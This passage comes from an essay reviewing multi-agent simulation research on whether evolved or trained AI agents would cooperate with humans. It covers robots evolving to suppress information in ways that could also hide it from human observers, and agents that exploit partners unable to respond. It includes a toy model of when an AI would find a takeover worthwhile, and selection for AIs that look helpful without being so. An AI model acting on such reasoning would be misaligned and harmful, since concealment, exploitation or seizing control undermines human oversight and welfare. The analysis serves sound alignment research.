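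Unrelated robots can even evolve to avoid helping. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* compares pairs of clones with pairs of unrelated robots. None of the robots could remember the past, so they could not return favours. The clones evolved to help each other often. The unrelated robots helped less than they did when they could not see their partners and could help only by accident. The paper notes that collisions are often harmful to robots, so the unrelated robots may have kept their distance for safety and helped less as a side effect.

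### Robots that hide food

Selection can also make agents less informative. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) placed groups of ten unrelated robots in a three-metre-square arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only from very close up. Robots gained a point for every moment near the food and lost one for every moment near the poison. Each robot had a blue light that the others could see. In every generation, the software selected the top-scoring 20% of the 1,000 robots, mixed and mutated their genes, and assigned the offspring to new groups at random.

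At first the robots flashed their lights at random. Once they had evolved to find the food and stay beside it, much of the blue light came from there, so other robots could find food by heading for the light. This was bad for a robot that was already feeding, because only eight of the ten could fit around the food and they sometimes pushed each other away.

When the robots' use of the light could evolve, the information it gave about the food peaked in generation 16 and then fell sharply. From about generation 50, the robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison or elsewhere. The robots were not scored on their use of the light, and none had to understand what others would learn from it. Robots that happened to light up less near the food had fewer other robots around them there and left more offspring.

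The robots never concealed the food completely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near it, but 11.2% lit up there more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues explain that as the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so shining put a robot at less of a disadvantage and selection against it weakened. Mutations could then keep some robots in the population whose light still revealed the food. Long selection removes a generous habit only while the habit puts an individual at a disadvantage, and that disadvantage can shrink as others stop exploiting the habit.

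The experiment also suggests that watching evolved agents may not be enough to supervise them. Rivals and human observers may rely on the same visible signs, so selection to hide something from rivals could also hide it from people. This did not hinder the researchers, who could measure everything the robots did.

### Scarcity and skill

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind varied the agents' environment to see when the agents became aggressive. The researchers trained pairs of agents by reinforcement learning, each with its own reward. In a game called Gathering, the agents collected apples, which were worth 1 point each and grew back after a delay. Each agent could fire a beam, and a rival hit twice disappeared from the game for a while. A hit earned no points, so an agent's only reason to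 fire was to have the apples to itself.

After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly and a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less if apples were plentiful or the rival soon returned. When apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, removing a rival brought no advantage and the agents did not learn to do it. When an agent's firing rate changed during training, it almost always rose.

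In the other game, Wolfpack, two agents hunted a third. When either hunter touched the prey, every hunter within a certain distance received a reward, which was larger if both were there. Agents hunted together more when this bonus or the distance was larger. They either met first and hunted as a pair, or one found the prey and waited for the other to arrive.

Leibo and colleagues also found that agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Their explanation is that a larger network helps an agent learn the harder behaviour in each game. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone.

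Extra capacity had opposite effects in two games that both have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma under some settings. This is hard to reconcile with any simple claim about ability, whether the pessimists' view that fitter agents will be less kind to those who can't reciprocate or Waser's view that intelligent agents will become cooperative. It also means that simple agents may be peaceful because they are incompetent. If they leave each other alone because they cannot aim, their behaviour is a poor guide to what more capable agents would do in the same world.

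In both games, by contrast, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes later, when there are more apples to pick. The theory of repeated games predicts that patient agents cooperate more, but it assumes that a partner can remember a refusal and punish it. The Gathering agents chose each action from what they could see at that moment, so they couldn't remember how a rival had treated them. Foresight therefore gives little protection against defection when partners don't remember, or can't respond to, what was done to them.

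### Adding guilt and envy

Cooperation is harder to learn in larger groups, especially when the harm from selfishness takes time to appear. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents in two games that pose this problem. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the field to clean a polluted water supply, which starts each episode too dirty for any to grow. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. A spot with three apples close to it recovers ten times as fast as a spot with one, and a patch picked bare never recovers. Agents rewarded only for the apples they ate did badly in both games.

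The researchers then changed the agents' rewards. They adapted a formula from economics for people who dislike unequal outcomes:

U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Here r_i is the agent's own score, N is the number of agents, and the sums run over the other agents j. The number α sets the strength of envy, the penalty for having less than others, and β sets the strength of guilt, the penalty for having more. Suppose one agent has 10 apples and the other four have 6 each. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that gave the best results, the reward falls from 6 to 1 for each of the four and from 10 to 9.8 for the leader. Because agents collect apples at different times, the software compared running scores that gave recent apples more weight.

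Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned the water and the group earned a high total. Envy worked better in Harvest, where one envious agent in five was enough. Agents in both games could fine each other; the agent imposing the fine lost 1 point and the agent receiving it lost 50. The envious agent fined those that picked too much, and the apples lasted, but the fines took away a large part of the group's gains. Envy did not help in Cleanup, because a fine discourages an agent from staying in the field without teaching it to clean.

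These penalties also solve a learning problem. An agent that strips an apple patch is rewarded at once and suffers much later, so it has trouble connecting the two. Guilt or envy supplies a penalty while the selfish behaviour is still going on. When the researchers delayed that penalty, most of the benefit disappeared. Some of the cooperation may therefore have come from agents learning what was good for them in the long run, which requires little concern for others.

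That explanation can't fully account for the results of a separate test, in which two agents were in separate rooms and one could press a button to send its uneaten apples to the other. Guilty agents pressed the button significantly more often than ordinary agents did, even though pressing it could only lower their own score.

This comes closer to sacrifice than anything in the earlier games, but the designers had written it into the reward. Hughes and colleagues left open whether evolution could produce such a reward by itself. They also admit that guilty agents are easy to exploit, since guilt worked only when most of the group had it. The software gave each agent the running scores of all the others, and the formula compared only those scores. Humans have no such score, so designers would have to choose some measure of how well people were doing before they could extend the agents' guilt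 to humans.

### Unfamiliar partners

All these agents dealt with partners from the population in which they had evolved or trained. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced tests of how agents behave with others they have never met. Agents first train together on a game for a billion steps. They then play the same game, without learning any further, with partners trained separately to have particular habits, such as cleaning only when others clean. The first version contained 21 games for two to sixteen players and about 85 tests.

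The researchers trained agents with three learning methods and made selfish and "prosocial" versions of most of the agents. Selfish agents received their own reward, and prosocial agents received the average reward of everyone in the game. The prosocial agents did worse overall. In two of the games, some of them scored about as well as selfish agents during training but closer to random play when they met strangers. They had practised only with cooperators, so they had not learned to protect themselves from defectors. This matches theory, in which unconditional helpers do well until defectors arrive.

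In Clean Up, a version of the water-cleaning game, the result was reversed. Only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random play, because selfish agents did not learn to keep the river clean. A shared reward can therefore produce cooperation where self-interest fails, but it can also leave agents defenceless. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that agents will have to balance selfishness and prosociality depending on whom they meet.

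The main Melting Pot score counts only what the tested agents earn. The researchers also measured what the strangers earned, since this may indicate how the agents would affect humans. On average, the strangers earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones, except in games about cooking and chemistry, where the prosocial agents were poor partners because they had learned the games badly. The strangers' earnings would matter more to people who have to live alongside such agents, and ranking agents by the main score could favour ones that are worse for those people.

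In a 2023 contest, researchers entered agents to be tested with new partners in games that mix shared and conflicting interests (*Melting Pot Contest*). The contest ranked them by their own average reward. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the rewards of the top 12 teams' agents with those of their partners and argues that the comparison supports using other measures as well.

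In one kind of Melting Pot test, every player is a copy of the same agent, which shows what happens when everyone behaves like that agent. In one chemistry game, some agents did well in their usual group but badly with copies of themselves, because each had learned a special role and relied on others to do the rest. Among agents that reproduce, a successful specialist would leave many copies and could soon be short of the partners it needs.

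*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), an update of the 2021 version, treats dealing with unfamiliar individuals as the most important kind of generalisation for human compatibility. However, the strangers in the 2021 tests were also artificial agents trained by reinforcement learning. Human partners would differ much more from the training group.

### Learning to influence a partner

Most of these learning agents treat their partners as a fixed part of the environment. But if a partner is also learning, an agent's actions affect how the partner behaves later, and an agent that accounts for this could train its partner. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that such agents can learn to cooperate in standard social dilemmas, even though each is rewarded only for its own results. Earlier methods of this kind typically assumed a particular learning rule for the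 partner, or divided agents into simple learners that changed quickly and more sophisticated ones that changed slowly and observed the simple learners.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google obtained cooperation without either. They trained agents on a 100-round repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of a donation game, in which helping gave the partner 2 points and took 1 from the helper. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy was defined by five randomly chosen probabilities of helping, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Agents weren't told what kind of partner they had, so they had to work this out from the partner's moves.

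With this mixture of partners, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. They ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed the fixed strategies, and also when the researchers kept those strategies but told each agent at the start what kind of partner it was facing. To cooperate, the agents therefore needed both a variety of partners and uncertainty about which kind they were playing.

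The researchers explain this by taking the process apart:

1. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its partner within a game and adjust to it.
2. The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion: it exploited the frozen agent's readiness to adjust and made it help on unfair terms.
3. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards helping more, and both learned to cooperate.

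The fixed strategies matter because they give agents a reason to keep adjusting to their partners, and partners can pressure an agent that adjusts. In the simulation by Press and Dyson, one side extorted and the other gave in. Here each side both extorted and gave in, which led to a fair result that neither had been designed to seek.

Partway through training, however, agents mostly defected against a fixed partner once they had identified it as unresponsive, meaning that it did not play anything like tit-for-tat. The payoffs explain why. Always helping such a partner over 100 rounds loses an agent 100 points, and each act of help it receives is worth 2. Always helping therefore beats never helping only if it leads the partner to help in more than 50 extra rounds, and few randomly chosen strategies respond that strongly. These agents cooperate with partners that can influence them and exploit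 those that can't, which is how pessimists expect AI agents to treat humans who have lost their bargaining power.

The results also depend on the learning method. One group of agents learned to predict how the game would go and used these predictions to plan 15 rounds ahead. Another group used a standard reinforcement-learning method without planning. Both groups cooperated after training with mixed partners. But when the researchers trained pairs of extortioners from the second group against each other, some pairs cooperated for a while and then returned to mutual defection.

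The fixed length of 100 rounds is another reason for caution, because cooperation breaks down once agents know which round is the last. Weis and colleagues say that 100 rounds are enough for their small networks to behave much as they would in an endless game. More capable agents might learn to count the rounds and stop cooperating. A designer could prevent this by ending games after a random number of rounds, but the example shows that cooperation can depend on agents being too simple to notice some feature of the game.

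Weis and colleagues consider their method a scalable way to produce cooperation, because today's large models already adapt to what they encounter within a conversation or task. They also say that getting self-interested agents to cooperate robustly when their goals conflict "remains an important open challenge", even though individual agents have become far more capable. Their experiment involves two players in the simplest kind of social dilemma.

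### How small these worlds are

The argument about highly fit agents concerns systems capable enough to affect what happens to humanity. The agents in these experiments are tiny by comparison:

| Experiment | Agents in one world | Neural network | Length of one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waibel and colleagues | 8 | 33 connection weights | 60 seconds |
| Mitri and colleagues | 10 | defined by 33 genes | 1,200 time units |
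| Gathering and Wolfpack | 2 learners | two layers of 32 units by default | 1,000 steps |
| Melting Pot | 2 to 16 | image-processing network with memory | usually 1,000 steps |
| Weis and colleagues | 2 | memory of 128 units | 100 rounds |

The agents' small size weakens some findings more than others. Hamilton's rule depends on who benefits from an action and who loses by it, so the robots' refusal to feed unrelated robots would probably recur in larger agents under the same selection. The effects of network size in Gathering and Wolfpack depend on which behaviour is harder to learn. For an agent that could easily learn both behaviours, the payoffs would matter more, and in Gathering they favour attack when apples are scarce.

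The worlds also leave out much of what helps people cooperate. The robots could signal only with a light, and the first version of Melting Pot deliberately omitted games about language. No agent could make a contract, ask others about a stranger's reputation or found an institution. Agents that could do these things might cooperate with each other far more than the robots and apple-pickers did. They could also tell members of their group from outsiders, which the robots that fed everyone in their group could not do.

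## Whether evolved cooperation extends to outsiders and to the weak

Agents that can recognise members of their own group can evolve to help only those members. Humans would not belong to the group, and they might also become too weak to insist on fair treatment.

### Generous at home, hostile abroad

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, asked how early humans could have evolved parochial altruism, which combines generosity towards one's own group with hostility to other groups. Both traits seem to put an individual at a disadvantage, because a generous person gives up resources for the group and a hostile one misses out on trade and may die fighting.

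In their simulation, every individual is either altruistic or selfish, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. Only parochial altruists fight, because selfish individuals won't risk death for their group. *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, the researchers' own summary of the program, starts with 20 groups of 26 individuals, all tolerant and selfish. Each generation then goes through these steps:

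1. Each group meets another. The chance of a peaceful meeting is the share of tolerant members in one group multiplied by the share in the other. In a peaceful meeting, tolerant members of both groups benefit from each other and parochial members gain nothing.
2. A hostile meeting becomes a war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters.
3. In a war, about 14% of the fighters on both sides die. The group with more fighters either wins or draws. If it wins, many of the losers die too, and the winners' offspring take their places.
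4. Within each group, altruists pay for a benefit that all members share equally. Individuals have offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and a quarter of the new generation changes groups.

Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another are fighters. If their meeting is hostile, there is a 20% chance of war. The stronger group then has a 60% chance of winning, and if it wins, it kills half of the losers who survived the fighting.

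Within a group, selection worked against parochial individuals and against altruists, who gave up 0.01 with each contribution and got back less than 0.001. Yet both traits were common in one of the two states where the population spent most of its time. In this warlike state, about 85% of individuals were altruistic, about 85% were parochial, and two-thirds were parochial altruists. In the other, peaceful state, about 15% had each trait and only 4% were parochial altruists. The population could switch from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations. Choi and Bowles conclude that neither trait would have survived without the other. Altruism spread because groups with many fighters won wars and replaced groups with few, and there would have been no wars without parochialism.

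Neither state would be good for humans dealing with such a population. Agents in the warlike state are generous to each other but attack outsiders, while those in the peaceful state trade with outsiders but make no sacrifices for anybody. Tolerant altruists, the type most likely to be generous to a human, are rare in both.

Larger groups and more migration make the groups more alike, which reduces both the number of parochial altruists and the number of deaths in war. A simulation's designer could choose these settings, or make conquest impossible. But conquest also sustains altruism in this model, so the designer would need to support altruism in another way, such as reciprocity. Choi and Bowles left out some other routes to altruism to isolate the effect of war, so their result doesn't show that tolerant altruists are always rare. They also point out that nobody has found genes for these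 traits, and that teaching and experience can redirect or override human parochialism. Agents that keep learning after their release might be similarly flexible.

### Favouring one's own kind

Agents can evolve to favour their own group without any wars. Hammond and Axelrod studied this with a simpler model in *The evolution of ethnocentrism* (2006). CoMSES Net's *Agent-Based Model for the Evolution of Ethnocentrism*, a modified version of that model, describes the basic rules. Agents live on a grid and play one-off prisoner's dilemmas with their neighbours. Each agent carries one of four arbitrary group tags. It has one fixed rule for neighbours with its own tag and another for everyone else, so it may help all its neighbours, none of them, only those with its own tag, or only those with a different one.

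Hammond and Axelrod found that favouring agents with the same tag became widespread under a broad range of conditions and supported very high levels of cooperation, even in one-off games. Tags have no effect on what an agent can do, but if offspring live near their parents and inherit their tags, a neighbour with the same tag is likely to be a relative. A human would have a tag that no agent in the population had ever carried, so agents that helped only their own kind would refuse to help the human.

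Cooperation in these worlds seems to depend mainly on who lives next to whom, as in Nowak's network model. Later work suggests that favouritism does not cause cooperation in this model. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* reports that more cooperation evolved when the model had no groups, and that the original findings were sensitive to assumptions about geography. Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011) similarly found that the simple cognition their agents needed could help maintain cooperation but did not create it.

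This is encouraging because a designer could leave out group markers and still get agents that help each other. Such agents would have no separate rule for strangers, so they might treat a human like any other neighbour. But they would help humans only because they had never needed to tell neighbours apart. If they later evolved or learned among recognisable groups, they could become as selective as Hammond and Axelrod's agents.

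### When the stronger side can use force

The threat of losing a partner's help does less to deter an agent that can take what it wants. The following simple extension of the repeated donation game illustrates this, but it is not a published model.

Suppose a strong agent and a human meet repeatedly. If the agent refuses to help, the human never helps it again, but at every later meeting the agent can seize a fraction f of the benefit b by force. Cooperating is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ) to the agent, as before. If the agent refuses at the first meeting, it gets b that time and fb at each later one. Cooperation pays if

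(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b + δfb/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ c/(b(1 − f))

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for δ is 0.33 if the agent can seize nothing and 0.67 if it can seize half the benefit. If it can seize 70% (f = 0.7), the threshold is 1.11, which δ can't reach because it is a probability. At f = 2/3, the agent gets 2 per meeting by force, the same as by cooperating. Above that, the agent has no reason to cooperate even if the relationship never ends.

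Reciprocity therefore doesn't require equal power, though Sotala and Yampolskiy's remark about tit-for-tat might suggest that it does. A weaker partner is safe as long as enough of what it provides has to be given willingly. An agent could seize computers and power stations more easily than it could force people to give honest advice or do careful work.

The fraction f would probably rise over time. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect people to leave more and more decisions to AIs as AIs take over human jobs, until the AIs are very difficult to replace even if they stop obeying. Agents could then take by force much of what they once needed people to provide.

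### What conflict costs

So far force has cost the agent nothing. If each seizure costs it k, the condition becomes

δ ≥ c/(b(1 − f) + k)

At f = 0.7, a loss of k = 0.6 from fighting brings the threshold back down from 1.11 to 0.67. People would only have to be able to do enough damage in a fight to make cooperation the better option for the agents, even if they could not win.

Optimists can point to many unequal relationships in nature that have settled into mutual benefit or avoidance. Humans could kill off honeybees but instead look after them because they pollinate crops. Swimmers usually keep away from jellyfish and rarely try to exterminate them. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking the young, apparently because they catch more rodents near the monkeys.

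Greater ability doesn't necessarily make conflict more attractive to an AI. An AI that could seize a country's electricity might also be able to build its own supply, and one that could outwit people could also negotiate with them. People might hire ants to inspect pipes if they could explain the job to them. Humans and AIs can talk to each other, so they could find many more deals than humans and ants could.

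But these examples don't show how often the weaker side does well. Humans have also driven many species extinct by clearing their habitats, usually without meaning to harm them. Avoidance works when there is enough room for both sides, and there may not be if agents are selected to acquire as many resources as possible.

An agent might also have to fight only once, if winning gave it permanent control. At f = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, refusing to cooperate is worth 21.9 and cooperating is worth 20, so seizing control is worthwhile only if the agent loses less than 1.9 in the fight. At δ = 0.99, the values are 210.9 and 200, and the agent would accept a loss of up to 10.9. A longer future therefore makes a takeover more attractive here, even though it encourages cooperation between equals.

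The war model also suggests that the prospect of losses in war protects evenly matched groups better than weaker ones. Choi and Bowles assume that evenly matched groups avoid fighting, as human groups and other primates tend to do. In their simulation, wars were most common when 40 to 70% of the population were parochial altruists, because groups were then more likely to differ in strength. There were fewer wars when nearly everyone was a parochial altruist.

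### Helping humans as insurance

AIs might keep helping humans if the AIs sometimes needed humans to rescue them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model competing lineages of AIs. A lineage is a set of copies with the same inherited policy, such as one company's family of models. In each generation, which is a cycle of training and deployment, a copy can either spend all its resources on making more copies or give up a fraction c of its resources to do something useful for humans. With a small probability p per cycle, a failure of shared software, hardware or power hits the whole lineage. Humans then restore some of the copies and may favour those that helped them.

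In the simplest case, humans restore only helpful copies and AIs cannot repair themselves. If a share x of a lineage's copies are helpful, the lineage's size after a failure is proportional to x. In a normal cycle, its growth is proportional to 1 − cx. Growth compounds over many cycles, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. Selection therefore favours the x that maximises

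p log x + (1 − p) log(1 − cx)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p/x = (1 − p)c/(1 − cx)

and therefore x = p/c, or 1 if p is larger than c. With a 5% chance of failure and a cost of 10%, half the copies help humans. A lineage with no helpful copies dies out at the first failure, while one with only helpful copies grows 10% more slowly than a selfish one in every normal cycle. Helping some of the time works like an insurance policy.

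#### How the insurance can fail

The insurance works only if humans favour the copies that helped them. If helpful AIs merely make humanity richer and better at maintaining all AIs, selfish lineages benefit equally and selection still favours them, as in the well-mixed donation game.

Suppose failures have a 2% chance per cycle and helping carries a 10% penalty. Lo and Zhao's formula implies that, even if the AIs cannot repair themselves, humans must restore more than 85.5% of helpful copies and less than 14.5% of selfish ones for any helping to evolve. If the AIs can repair themselves about a fifth as well as humans can repair them, selection favours no helping, however carefully humans choose which copies to restore. People could therefore lose their influence long before AIs became fully independent.

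Selection can push AIs towards that point. Once self-repair protects a lineage better than helping humans does for the same resources, selection favours lineages that switch entirely to self-repair. A growing AI population can also spread limited human help too thinly to matter. People who check which AIs deserve help do the work themselves while everyone benefits, so too few may check.

Regular rewards can work better than rescue. If humans also reward helpful copies in normal cycles, selection can favour lineages in which every copy helps. If helping uses 10% of a copy's normal resources and humans identify 90% of copies correctly, a reward of 12.5% of those resources is enough. This reward is the breeder's bonus, adjusted for the copies that humans misidentify.

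Punishment is less straightforward. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, humans misjudge 10% of copies and reduce the replication of those they consider selfish. Selection favours real helpfulness only if the reduction is between about 12% and 56%. If the penalty is smaller, selfishness is still the better strategy. If it is larger, it harms misjudged helpful copies so much that AIs do better by putting effort into looking helpful.

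#### Whether some help is enough

AIs could evolve to help humans a little and still do more harm than good. Lo and Zhao simulated populations in which helpful AI activity makes the human population grow and selfish activity makes it shrink. More people can repair more AIs, which favours helping, but a larger AI population also does more damage if too few of its members help. In 52% of 1,000 runs that differed only in when failures happened, the AIs became helpful enough within ten human generations to secure human growth. Early failures benefited humans by slowing the AIs' growth. AIs that could not repair themselves at all could not drive humans to extinction in the model, because as humans declined, each failure reduced the AIs' numbers further.

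The insurance argument assumes that copies in the same lineage choose independently, but copies of one model may well behave alike. If they all made the same choice in each cycle, a mixed policy would usually have no advantage, and a lineage would do best by always helping or never helping. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the costs and failure rates are hard to estimate.

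### Agents that police each other

Humans in that model have something to offer, whereas *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) asks whether agents could keep providing for people who have nothing to offer and no control. In its model, half the agents grow barley and half grow hops, so they must trade to make beer. Each agent sends some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in new farms, which inherit its principles. Sharing with humans therefore reduces an agent's fitness. However, agents can read each other's principles before trading and refuse to trade with any agent that neglects humans.

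Selfish agents outcompete agents that share with humans and trade with everyone. A rule against trading with selfish agents helps at first. But an agent that shares without enforcing the rule does just as well as one that enforces it, so enforcement can fade and let selfish agents return. A second rule, against trading with agents that don't enforce the first, has the same problem. Chassang proves that no finite series of such rules is stable. A rule that refers to itself is stable. Under this rule, agents trade only with agents that share with humans and follow the same rule.

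This protection has a limit. If rule-followers give half their beer to humans, they can drive out selfish agents only when they make up more than two-thirds of the population. Below that share, selfish agents can drive them out. Repeated mutations therefore tip the population into selfishness more easily than out of it. If mutations are very rare and equally likely in both directions, Chassang's formula implies that a population of only ten agents will, in the long run, consist of rule-followers 0.2% of the time.

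He proposes "pragmatic" enforcers, which share with humans and boycott other agents only when pragmatic agents are a large majority. In the minority they behave selfishly, so they are not at a disadvantage and can recover. With suitable settings, a population of pragmatic and selfish agents is entirely or almost entirely pragmatic at least half the time. But humans would receive nothing while pragmatic agents were in the minority, and people who depended on the beer might not survive until sharing resumed.

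#### A test with language models

Chassang tested these ideas with 100 farms run by OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. Each farm had principles written in English. After every round, the model revised these principles based on recent results, and new farms replaced 40 of the existing ones. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 rounds for each set of starting principles.

| Starting principles | Share of beer sent to humans | Units of beer sent to humans | Successful trades |
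|---|---|---|---|
| Give humans at least half | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also reject partners that don't share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also reject partners without a rule like this one | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic version | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

The self-referring rule increased the share that humans received but barely changed the amount, because the agents turned down so many trades. Pragmatic agents sent humans the most, though the evidence that they sent more than the other two kinds of enforcer is borderline (p-values of about 0.05).

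Sharing declined whatever the starting principles. In the last 20 rounds, the share going to humans averaged about 6% for the first three. Agents usually abandoned humans gradually, as their commitments weakened, became conditional, or gave way to notes about which seeds grew best. The experiment provides little evidence about how fast this would happen elsewhere, because Chassang chose high rates of replacement and revision to speed it up.

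Boycotts of outsiders can thus help humans if agents become outsiders by mistreating humans. Hammond and Axelrod's agents discriminate by tag, which would exclude people, whereas Chassang's discriminate by conduct, so people benefit without belonging to the group. But selection is unlikely to establish this norm on its own, because a wholly selfish population is also stable against rare mutants. Designers would have to give most agents the norm at the start.

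Boycotts also work only if agents need each other's goods and can check each other's principles. A boycott would not hurt an agent that could grow both barley and hops. Competition between groups would not favor sharing with humans either. Generosity within a group can make the group stronger, as it does in Choi and Bowles's model, but sending beer to humans slows the group's growth. A population that enforced sharing with humans perfectly could still grow more slowly than a separate population that kept everything.

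## Whether selection produces cooperative values or only cooperative strategies

Reciprocity, insurance and boycotts keep agents helping by making help benefit the helper, and an agent that helps only for that reason will stop when the benefit disappears. People would be safer with agents that wanted to help even without the benefit. Selection favours only fitness, but this doesn't rule out such agents, because a creature can leave many descendants without aiming to. Most animals do what they like doing, and their ancestors left descendants because they liked doing things that helped them survive and reproduce.

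### Inherited drives and learned behaviour

Two loops shape an agent that both evolves and learns. In the outer loop, selection changes what agents inherit over generations. In the inner loop, each agent learns during its life which actions bring reward. If agents inherit a reward function, the rule that sets how rewarding each experience is, then selection determines what they like, and they learn how to get it. Babies, for example, like sweet tastes from birth but have to learn where to find sweet food.

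Suppose agents in a simulated world find more food when they stay together. Some stay because they have worked out that it gets them food. Others stay because they have inherited a liking for company and find it rewarding in itself. Both types eat equally well and leave equally many copies, so selection favours neither. If food then becomes plentiful everywhere, only the sociable agents still have a reason to stay. More experience won't make them less sociable, because the inner loop reinforces whatever brings reward, and company still does. The liking can weaken only over generations, through the outer loop, so agents that stopped reproducing after their release would keep it unless somebody altered their reward function.

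Selection can favour agents that enjoy helping over agents that calculate whether to help. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose 95% of partners return an agent's help, for a net gain of 2 per meeting, and the other 5% never do, for a loss of 1. An agent that enjoys helping and helps everyone averages 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 1 = 1.85. An agent that checks each partner first averages 1.9, minus what it loses to the time and mistakes of checking. The friendly agent is fitter if that loss is more than 0.05 per meeting. More capable agents can probably check faster and more accurately, so prolonged selection for high fitness may replace a general liking for others with a more selective one.

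A drive can also extend to outsiders, because genes can specify its object only by rough signs. For a few hours after hatching, geese are ready to attach themselves to a conspicuous object and follow it around. The object is nearly always their mother, but it can be another animal or a boot. Agents that like company might become attached to humans in the same way if humans showed the right signs. However, an agent can like company without caring about anyone's welfare, and it might be willing to lock people in to keep them nearby.

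### Evolving a reward for others' success

Hughes and colleagues wrote guilt and envy into their agents' rewards by hand and left open whether evolution could produce such rewards. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) tried to evolve them in the same two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans the water. In Harvest, overpicking stops them growing back. Each game lasted 1,000 steps and, as before, had five players who could fine each other.

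Each agent had a large policy network that chose its actions and a tiny reward network that gave it extra reward. Agent i's total reward at each step was

r_i + v₁ max(0, w₁·f_i + b₁) + v₂ max(0, w₂·f_i + b₂)

Here r_i is the reward from the game itself, and f_i is a list of the five players' running scores, with the agent's own score first. A running score fades by 2.5% per step, so an apple counts for half as much after about 27 steps. The remaining letters stand for the reward network's 14 parameters. For example, when others have recently eaten, the agent gets extra reward if w₁ and v₁ are both positive, but loses reward if w₁ is positive and v₁ is negative.

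In the inner loop, the policy network learned to increase the total reward. In the outer loop, the software copied successful reward networks with small random changes. Fitness counted only apples minus fines, so a reward network had to lead to behaviour that brought in more apples after fines, and could not spread merely by giving its agent more reward.

Wang and colleagues varied who played with whom. In random matching, any five of the 50 agents could play together. In assortative matching, the software ranked agents by their recent cooperativeness and grouped those with similar ranks. It measured cooperativeness by time spent cleaning in Cleanup and by how far an agent's score fell below the group average in Harvest. They also varied whether each agent had its own reward network, copied according to that agent's score, or all five players shared one, copied according to the group's total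 score.

| Matching | Reward network | Group's total score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| Random | Each agent's own | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Assortative | None | No better than random matching |
| Assortative | Each agent's own | Very high in both games |
| Random | Shared by all five | About as high as with assortative matching |

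With random matching and separate reward networks, an agent whose network favored cleaning made apples grow for everyone, and the others ate them. This is the donation game in a well-mixed population again, and selection removed the networks that favored cleaning. Assortative matching directed the benefits of cleaning to other cleaners. When all five players shared one reward network, no player could have a more selfish network and exploit the others during the game. In Hamilton's rule, this corresponds to a relatedness of 1 between the players' reward networks. Agents with the shared network did about as well as those with the guilt and envy that Hughes and colleagues had written by hand.

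The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two terms shrank almost to nothing, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to find others' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both terms stayed large but had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to react against others that picked too much. Agents generally did worse when they responded to the rewards that others expected instead of those that others had just received, probably because the expectations were too unreliable until the agents had learned the game.

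Selection can therefore produce agents that get an internal reward when others do well, even if nobody writes that reward by hand. But the successful runs needed a designer to sort the agents by cooperativeness or to score reward networks by how well the whole group did. The agents also knew each other's rewards exactly, and the experiment included no outsiders. If a stand-in for a human had played too, and its score had counted towards the group's total, the same method might have evolved a reward for human success. The researchers also did not test how long the agents would keep cleaning if moved to a world where cleaning no longer produced apples.

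### The human case

A drive that outlasts its usefulness can still benefit others, but it also means that agents can stop doing what selection favoured. Humans are the standard example. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness in our ancestors, which counts the gene copies an individual passes on and those it helps relatives pass on. Yet he noted that once people became intelligent enough to pursue this deliberately, they invented condoms. Soares considers this a warning that an AI may appear to share our goals during training and depart from them as it becomes more capable.

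Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, replies that humans are an enormous success measured by gene copies, with more than 10,000 times as many as a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually made a species lose interest in reproducing, he argues, we might have found the ruins of dinosaur or elephant civilisations that died out that way. Many people have no children, but evolution normally produces varied individuals, only some of which reproduce, and in his view only the fate of the species matters. One reader answered that the lack of ruins could equally mean that intelligence itself rarely evolves.

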